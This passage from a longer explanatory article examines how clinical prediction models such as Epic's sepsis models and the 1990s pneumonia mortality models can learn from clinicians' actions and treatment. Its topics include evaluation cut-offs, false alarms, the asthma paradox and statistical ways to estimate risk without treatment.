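| Definition | Main use | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model training | A culture and antibiotics close together in time, plus worsening organ function |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | At least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever, plus organ dysfunction |
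| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction |

Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require a culture and antibiotics, which doctors decide whether to order, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats never counts as having sepsis, however ill they become. All three definitions also require organ dysfunction, which may appear in the record only when a blood test comes back. By then, the doctor who ordered the test may have been worried for some time.

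### The first Epic model

Epic developed its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and released it in 2018. The model used penalised logistic regression. Like the bilirubin formula in the previous section, this method multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, but training also penalises large weights. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, procedures and medications, including antibiotics. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert to staff.

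Epic's developers identified sepsis in their training data from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to Karandeep Singh in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh, who worked on both of the Michigan evaluations described below, objects that a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. An antibiotic order could be both an input to the model and the event it was trained to predict.

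Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis that relied less on billing, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It flagged the other 843, so about one alert in eight was correct. Of those 843 patients, 660 had received antibiotics in time anyway. The remaining 183 had not, and they are the patients whose care an alert could most plausibly have improved.

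Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and that the threshold was too low for most doctors and nurses. It also said that in live use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

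A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would not have raised the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, though the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them. Epic also told TechTarget that hospital administrators can see the model's full formula and inputs, so a hospital could check which of its doctors' actions the model used.

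Other hospitals got similar results on average. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation in results came from differences between hospitals rather than chance. In one study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

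### Accuracy before the first order

To test whether the first model depended on doctors' suspicions, which a low AUROC doesn't show, Kamran and colleagues measured its accuracy before doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 adult hospital stays, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis, at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. They left out patients who arrived with sepsis and those whom staff treated before taking a first set of vital signs.

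The study used the first order for a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis. In 3,193 of the sepsis cases (84.8%), at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The first order was a lactate test in 47.1% of sepsis cases, antibiotics in 23.7% and a culture in 20.0%. The orders typically came only a short time before the patient met the criteria, with a median of 55 minutes for antibiotics, 46 minutes for cultures and 43 minutes for lactate tests.

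For each stay, the researchers took the patient's highest score before a cut-off, because a hospital's alert goes off the first time the score passes the threshold. They then repeated the analysis with different cut-offs:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
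| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The cut-offs at antibiotic orders and at lactate orders gave values between those for fluids and cultures, with the larger drop for lactate.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 reflects timing, since a score produced after sepsis has begun doesn't predict its onset. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is relevant to judgement dependence, because it shows that before any of the four orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it flagged 20% of the septic patients, with a positive predictive value of 5%. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information.

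The size of each drop depends on how often and how early doctors placed the order, as well as on how much the order reveals. Doctors ordered fluids for fewer than a third of the septic patients, and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so the fluids cut-off removed few useful scores. Cultures were ordered often and early. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, but acknowledge that diagnostic orders also tend to come before treatment orders, so the model has less data to use.

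Having less data could alone explain some of the fall. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first suspicious order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers addressed this in two ways. First, they divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders they already had. The model did worse before the first suspicious order in every group, but the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

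Second, they built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before the first order, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model.

If having less and earlier data reduced both models' performance equally, it would account for about three-fifths of the fall in Epic's AUROC, and the loss of doctors' orders would account for the rest. This estimate is rough because the effect may differ between the models, and nursing scores may reflect some of the nurses' own judgement. Yang and colleagues also point out that a cut-off changes which patients and predictions count, so the drop can't directly measure the contribution of clinical judgement.

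Removing the orders would not have fixed the problem, since the comparison model also performed close to chance before the first order. A more sophisticated model might have found some signal in the early vital signs, but Kamran and colleagues weren't trying to build the best possible model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its developers trained it to predict Sepsis-3 instead of billed sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

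The new version still receives information about what staff have done. Dutta and colleagues list medications given, procedures and nurses' assessments among its inputs, alongside vital signs and laboratory values. At their hospitals, the model also received nearly all missing values without anyone filling them in, so it could learn from which tests doctors had ordered, like the tree-based methods in the previous section.

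Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. All four had retrained the model on their own patients and were using it to alert staff. The researchers measured its accuracy before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and again before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

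| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the criteria (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median warning before the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

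The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at the cut-off, compared with 0.15 in Kamran and colleagues' study of the first version. This smaller drop is the best evidence that a widely used sepsis model can rank patients by risk before doctors place the usual orders.

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version silently on the same patients, and its AUROC before patients met the criteria was 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site, both before the criteria and before the first order, so an easier test does not fully explain the improvement. Wong and colleagues could not say how much of it came from local retraining. Retraining may not have been essential, because a study at three hospitals near Boston found an AUROC of 0.86 without it.

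Still, these patients were easier to rank than the inpatients in Kamran and colleagues' study, because many were low-risk patients who had visited an emergency department and gone home within hours. The two systems with the shortest stays, Emory and MetroHealth, had the highest AUROCs. This effect can be large. In Dutta and colleagues' study of 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department.

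The results also leave out some patients with early sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count, a common blood test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Their scores would have been reliable only if staff had already run the test.

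Live alerts could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may meet the Sepsis-3 criteria as a result, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently from March to August 2024, and their overall AUROC was within the same range.

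### How the definition of sepsis affects the test

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' analysis with each of the three definitions of sepsis. When they counted only scores from before a culture or antibiotic order, accuracy fell slightly for SEP-1 but did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. They concluded that the new version did not have the first version's weakness.

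That result is less reassuring than it sounds for Sepsis-3, because Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the culture order or the antibiotic order, whichever came first. An analysis that stops at onset therefore already excludes most of what happens after those orders, and adding a cut-off at the same orders removes little more.

The first lactate order is a more demanding cut-off, because it is not part of the definition. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second measure tends to rise when the outcome is more common, so the cut-off may have left a group of sicker patients who were harder to tell apart. Wong and colleagues found almost no fall in AUROC, with values of 0.81 to 0.90 before lactate orders. They kept patients without a lactate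 order in the analysis, which may be why the results differ.

Neither study can show whether the model finds septic patients whom doctors never suspect. Wong and colleagues say that their definition of sepsis covered only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If the model alerts for a patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats, the evaluation counts that alert as a false alarm.

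The definition may also put the onset too late to be useful. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using descriptions of eight real sepsis cases (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 2025). On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

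Dutta and colleagues' model raised alerts a median of 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. If the survey's 7.0 hours applied to those patients, a typical correct alert would arrive more than three hours after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. The survey probably exaggerates the gap, because all its cases were sepsis and a clinician reading a short case description has fewer distractions than one looking after a full ward. Eight cases are also too few to establish a general figure. But the survey shows that a model can predict its label well in advance and still be late for the decision it is supposed to help with.

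### False alarms

The second version still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated that, at the scores needed to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 to find one who would develop it at any later point in the same stay. Alerts were most frequent just after admission. Dutta and colleagues found that no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

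The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. Most evaluations use each patient's highest score, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. The study without local retraining was *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two approaches in 31,951 hospital stays.

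When Tuttle and colleagues used one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. They then evaluated each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after the first. When they simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

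Other researchers found higher AUROCs when they judged scores one at a time. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay before averaging. In their data, 72.4% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a model can look better in a pooled analysis by giving new arrivals higher scores. Comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage.

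### Intensive care

Dutta and colleagues compared the second version's accuracy in different parts of the hospital. For Sepsis-3 within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the lower scores to patients in those settings being more alike, since many people in intensive care already have abnormal vital signs or failing organs.

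Orders may also add less in intensive care, as they did when Shi and colleagues predicted deaths there. But Dutta and colleagues did not report their cut-off analysis separately for each type of unit.

Accuracy doesn't have to be lower in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues cite DeepAISE, a model from Emory University with a reported AUROC of 0.90 in intensive care. But its developers tested it only on past records, from different patients.

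### Effects on care

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues' results with evidence about patient outcomes. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published benefits from the same model, including antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use, and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Epic (2021) had earlier pointed to an independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

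These findings don't necessarily conflict with Kamran and colleagues' results. An alert that only passes on a doctor's suspicion can still lead to earlier antibiotics if it reaches a nurse or pharmacist while the doctor is busy with another patient.

The evidence of benefit is mixed, however. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. The 44% figure comes from a study by Cull and colleagues, which compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would fall even if the alert prevented no deaths.

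A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 encounters in one health system, before and after Epic's model became visible to clinicians in August 2024. The researchers used records from the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the model. After the change, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%.

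The estimated drop in deaths, which came with less antibiotic use, looks too large for a sepsis alert to explain. It amounts to a third of all expected deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. Encounters also fell from about 195 a day before the change to 111 a day after it, so the two periods may have included different kinds of patients. The estimates can adjust only for differences that the records capture.

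## Asthma and pneumonia, where treatment hides the risk

Treatment seemed to make asthma look protective in the 1990s pneumonia study, which was part of a University of Pittsburgh project. In the sepsis studies, doctors' actions had the opposite effect and marked patients as high-risk.

### Which patients could go home

The Pittsburgh researchers wanted to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of inpatient treatment at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient treatment. If a model could identify patients who were very unlikely to die, doctors could send them home with antibiotics.

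The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of them died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 inputs for each patient included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, but no record of treatment.

One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches for "if-then" statements that fit the data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples. If a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen level above a certain threshold, the program predicts low risk. If systolic blood pressure is below 60, it predicts high risk. When rules give different predictions for a patient, the program adds up the strength of the rules for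 each prediction.

A second program chose which rules to keep, based on how much weight the researchers gave to missed deaths and to needless admissions. With equal weights, the chosen rules were right about 90% of patients, but only because they called almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a needless admission, the rules called 1,521 patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. This low-risk group included 35% of the test patients and met the doctors' target of about 1% mortality.

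But all those patients had been in hospital, so the data couldn't show what would have happened to them at home, as Ambrosino and colleagues noted. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. Asthma became the famous example of how this assumption could fail.

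Another, less discussed weakness of the data is possible temporal leakage. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so it may include values that a doctor in the emergency department didn't yet have when deciding whether to admit the patient.

### Why the neural network never reached patients

The usual source for the asthma story is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the neural networks in the Pittsburgh project. According to this account, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Following a model trained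 on these data would mean sending them home.

The project's researchers had hoped to test a model in a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate. But if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks almost certainly had too, and nobody could read a neural network to check. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

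The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which gives each input a visible weight. This model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network may have sacrificed little accuracy, although people often cite this episode as a choice between accuracy and safety. Caruana and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of about 0.02 on the data from the 78 hospitals. The larger gap matches results in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study, which used a different group of 2,287 patients. In that study, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.829 after training on 800 patients but 0.774 after training on 1,601. The researchers suggested that the way they selected inputs may have caused the drop.

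The rule learner, whose rules people could read, scored 0.851 on the same patients, against 0.863 for the best neural network. The difference was not statistically significant. In the 1997 comparison of eight methods, all the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that they would need hundreds of thousands of patients, on average, to show that logistic regression differed from another method.

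### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model calculates a separate score for each input and adds the scores together. Their version also includes some scores that depend on two inputs at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

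Here p is the predicted probability of death, xⱼ is one input, such as age, and fⱼ is the curve that turns that input's value into a score. The left side is the log-odds of death. In logistic regression each fⱼ must be a straight line, but here it can take any shape that fits the data.

The training program builds the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single input. It then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The final model has a term for each of the 46 inputs and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, 56 terms in total. The researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and used the variation in the results to draw error bars.

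A reader can plot each single-input term as a graph of score against input, and each two-input term as a heat map. Positive scores raise the predicted risk and negative scores lower it. The age curve is flat at about −0.25 until age 50, then climbs to about 0.35 by 85. Adding 1 to the total score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

A patient's total starts at about −2.1, which corresponds to the average risk of 11%. An age of 86 adds 0.35, which raises the predicted risk to about 15%. Very low diastolic blood pressure can add up to 1 more, which would raise the risk to as much as about 32%. Anyone checking the prediction can see what each fact contributed.

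| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The readable model was the most accurate of the five, though the differences are small. It also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Because every term averages zero over the training patients, an expert can remove the asthma term without changing the model's average prediction much. The expert can also redraw the term's graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

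The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked wrong in the same way. Both conditions lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. They recommended further investigation before editing the terms. The explanation for chest pain is uncertain, partly because the 1997 paper lists this input as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Such pain might bring people to hospital sooner, but a doctor would interpret it differently from a history of heart trouble.

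The model's graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, shows lower risk at zero, the value recorded for most patients. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, which would be a case of informative presence. But the database used zero for both missing and normal values, as Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997. The low risk at zero could come from patients whose doctors saw no need for the test, patients with a normal result, or both, and these data don't distinguish the two groups.

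Heart rate had the same coding. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. The researchers noticed this only because the graph looked strange. (Odd jumps in such curves can also help to reveal the influence of doctors' decisions, as a later section explains.)

### How good care makes asthma look protective

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, and that intensive care cuts this to 5%. Doctors send 90% of them to intensive care, and the other 10% have the same underlying risk. The mortality in the hospital's records is then

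0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 7%.

If 11% of the other pneumonia patients die, asthma appears to reduce the risk by more than a third. A model trained on these records would predict that 70 of the next 1,000 patients with asthma will die, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If the hospital used that prediction to send all 1,000 home, 250 would die.

The earlier formula can be extended to a treatment that only some patients receive. If a share c of them get it, regardless of their individual risk, the condition looks protective whenever ce is greater than 1 − r₀/r₁. Here c is 90% and e, the share of deaths that intensive care prevents, is 80%, so ce is 72%. With r₀ at 11% and r₁ at 25%, the threshold is 56%, so the condition looks protective.

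Treatment can hide much of the danger without crossing that threshold. If only half of the patients with asthma went to intensive care, 15% would die. Asthma would then look somewhat dangerous, as any doctor would expect, so nobody reading the model would have a reason to question the graph. But the model would put the risk of sending these patients home 10 percentage points too low. Experts who look for surprising patterns are therefore likely to find only the most extreme cases.

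### Usual care and a stated treatment

The 7% is the patient's risk under usual care, meaning the probability of death if doctors treat the patient as they have usually treated similar patients. The 25% is a risk under a stated treatment, meaning the probability of death if the patient were given a specified treatment or none.

A health insurer forecasting deaths among its members needs to know their risk under usual care, because that is the care they will receive. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, slides from a talk, described the unedited pneumonia model as good for insurers but said it needed repair before a hospital could use it for admissions. An admission decision changes the care a patient gets, so the hospital needs to know the risk under a stated treatment.

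To estimate the risk at home, researchers need to know which treatment each patient received and why. They also need some patients who went home and who were comparable, given those reasons, to the ones who didn't. If Z stands for the recorded reasons, U for the model's inputs and Y(home) for the outcome the patient would have at home, then under these conditions

P(Y(home)=1 | U) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | U, treated at home, Z=z) × P(Z=z | U).

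The formula averages the death rate for each set of reasons among home patients, weighting each rate by how common that set of reasons is among all patients.

An example in which doctors choose more carefully than in the first shows why their reasons matter. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with asthma are very breathless. Without intensive care, 30% of the breathless patients and 5% of the others would die, so the overall untreated risk is still 25%. Doctors send 95% of the breathless patients and 70% of the others to intensive care.

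| | Breathless | Not breathless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients with asthma | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Without intensive care | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths without intensive care | 12 | 3 | 15 |

A researcher who looked only at the 100 patients without intensive care would estimate the untreated risk at 15%, because most of them weren't breathless. If the records include breathlessness, the researcher can correct for this by counting each breathless patient 20 times (800/40) and each of the others 3⅓ times (200/60). The weighted group has 250 deaths among 1,000 patients, which gives the correct untreated risk of 25%.

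The correction fails if doctors judged breathlessness by eye and didn't write it down. It also fails if they sent every breathless patient to intensive care, because there would then be nobody to count 20 times. The data from the 78 hospitals had this second problem in its most extreme form. They included no patients treated at home, so neither more patients of the same kind nor a better algorithm would have helped.

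The 2,287 patients in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study included people treated at home, but the main analysis still assumed that hospital patients recommended for home treatment would have done equally well there. The best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 132 of those 394 had been in hospital. Five of the 394 (1.3%) had what the researchers called a dire outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8%) whom doctors treated at home. The estimate of nearly $1.5 billion in annual savings, which the researchers called preliminary, depended on the same assumption.

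### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Giving the model each patient's treatment as an input can work for treatments patients are already receiving, but an admission model has to make its prediction before anyone has decided on intensive care. Statisticians call treatment that begins after the prediction "treatment drop-in".

In 2018, Sperrin and colleagues tested several ways to predict patients' risk without treatment in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*. They simulated patients who could start treatment at two points in time. Ignoring treatment gave risk estimates that were too low. Adding treatment at the start as an input also gave estimates that were too low, as did training only on patients who were untreated at the start, because some of them began treatment later.

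The method that worked in the simulations was a marginal structural model. It weights patients much as in the breathlessness example, but repeats the weighting as their condition and treatment change. The researchers also applied it to statins, which lower cholesterol. Models that ignored whether patients started statins after the prediction underestimated what their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease would be without the drugs.

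In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues set out the possible questions more generally in *Prediction meets causal inference*. They argued that developers should state what a prediction assumes about later treatment, and described four options. For the pneumonia patients, these would mean:

| Approach | What the model would predict |
|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death under usual care |
| Composite | Death or a move to intensive care, whichever happens first |
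| While untreated | Death before any move to intensive care |
| Hypothetical | Death if the patient never went to intensive care |

Only the last option answers the question that matters for patients who would go without intensive care, and it needs the strongest assumptions. The composite option is easier to estimate and would stop intensive care from making asthma look safe, but it treats a precautionary transfer to intensive care as being as bad as a death. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study used a similar composite, whose dire outcomes included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom doctors moved to intensive care only as a precaution because of asthma would still have counted as doing well.

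A model of untreated risk is also hard to test, because ordinary accuracy measures compare its predictions with what happened under usual care. In the first asthma example, a model that gives patients with asthma their true untreated risk of 25% has a Brier score of 0.098 for those patients. A model that predicts 7% has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.065, so a developer who relied on the score would choose it, even though it would be more dangerous to use for admissions.

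In *Prediction Under Interventions* (2024), Keogh and van Geloven proposed a solution that follows patients in the test data only for as long as they receive the treatment in question, and weights them to represent everyone else. Researchers can then calculate the usual accuracy measures as if all patients had received that treatment. The weights, like the model, rely on the assumption that the records contain the reasons for treatment. If some reasons are missing, both the model and its test can be wrong.

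### Did intensive care really explain the pattern?

The published studies don't show that intensive care caused the low mortality among patients with asthma. The 46 inputs didn't include intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma received it or how much it helped them. Ambrosino and colleagues' paper doesn't print the asthma rule, and neither of Cooper and colleagues' papers reports a result for asthma. Researchers who had worked closely with the project's doctors appear to have inferred the explanation from medical knowledge.

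The lower death rate among patients with asthma has other plausible explanations. In his 2017 slides, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek medical care sooner. Doctors may also admit people with asthma for mild pneumonia that they would treat at home in anyone else. The hospital's patients with asthma would then include more mild cases, and fewer would die even if hospital care made no difference to them. Age could also contribute, since pneumonia patients with asthma tend to be younger, although the additive model already took age into account.

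The decision about whom to send home depends on which explanation is right. Sending these patients home could be deadly if intensive care keeps them alive, but some could probably go home safely if many of them have mild pneumonia. Both explanations predict the same low mortality in records that contain only hospital patients.

Later studies support the pattern more clearly than the explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. All the patients were in intensive care, so being there can't explain the difference. But the figures aren't adjusted for age or other differences, and doctors may have sent patients with asthma to intensive care when they were less ill than those without it.

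A study of hospital patients during the 2009 influenza pandemic, reported by MDedge, fits the intensive care explanation even less well. Of the patients with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of those without, although pneumonia was about equally common in both groups on admission. If doctors had routinely sent patients with asthma to intensive care, the figure for asthma should have been higher. Early admission and steroid treatment seemed to help, but after the researchers adjusted for both, patients with asthma still had 45% lower odds of death or intensive care.

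Studies of COVID-19 have had mixed results on whether patients with asthma are less likely to die. In *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of studies from Spain, the odds of death among hospital patients were 27% lower for those with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies with 10,136 patients and found no clear difference (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10). Some studies of ordinary pneumonia also found fewer deaths among patients with asthma, while others found similar outcomes.

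These studies can't settle what happened in American hospitals in the late 1980s, when treatment was different, but they make it doubtful that intensive care is the whole explanation. The case against using the model for admissions doesn't depend on that explanation, because hospital patients with asthma also receive oxygen, steroids and close observation, and the data don't show how they would do without this care.

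### Deleting, redrawing or estimating

In his slides, Caruana warns against fixing the problem by deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model. He says developers must keep such features in the model. One good reason is that other inputs can take over the deleted feature's effect.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients. Of the 1,000 with asthma, 7% die and 800 wheeze. Of the 9,000 without asthma, 11% die and 900 wheeze. Wheezing makes no difference to mortality in either group, so a model that includes asthma gives wheezing no weight. A model trained without the asthma column can only compare the 1,700 patients who wheeze, of whom 9.1% die, with the 8,300 who don't, of whom 10.9% die. It therefore learns to predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze, including the 900 who don't have asthma.

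The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data included wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other illnesses. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a correlated input and retraining the model would change the graphs for the remaining inputs. In a model with thousands of inputs, the effect of asthma could spread across prescriptions, clinic visits and old test results, where nobody would recognise it.

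Keeping asthma in the model during training avoids this, because the asthma term can absorb most of the effect. An expert can then set that term to zero without retraining. In the example, everyone would have a predicted risk of about 10.5%. This removes the misleading advantage, but 10.5% is still less than half of the 25% risk that patients with asthma would face without intensive care.

| Repair | Predicted risk for patients with asthma in the example |
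|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Delete asthma and retrain | 9.1% with wheezing, 10.9% without |
| Keep asthma in training, then set its term to zero | 10.5% |
| Redraw the asthma term | Whatever the expert chooses |
| Estimate the risk without intensive care | 25%, if the records contain the reasons for treatment and comparable untreated patients |

An expert can raise the prediction to any level by redrawing the asthma term, but the data don't show which level is right. Raising it from 7% to 25% would mean adding about 1.5 to the score for asthma. A doctor can say with some confidence that the score should go up, but is unlikely to know by how much. The same change would also apply to every patient with asthma, from people who rarely need an inhaler to those who have been on a ventilator.

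Caruana and colleagues mention two other fixes discussed in the 1990s. The researchers could have left out patients with asthma, but then the model would have had no basis for predicting their risk. They could also have labelled every patient with asthma as having died, to reflect the care they needed, but this would have confused needing care with dying.

All these repairs leave the model's other terms unchanged. Doctors also treat patients with very low blood pressure or a high fever more intensively, so the graphs for those terms also show the risk that remains after treatment. Correcting the asthma term reduces one known error, but the model still predicts deaths in hospital rather than what would happen to patients at home.

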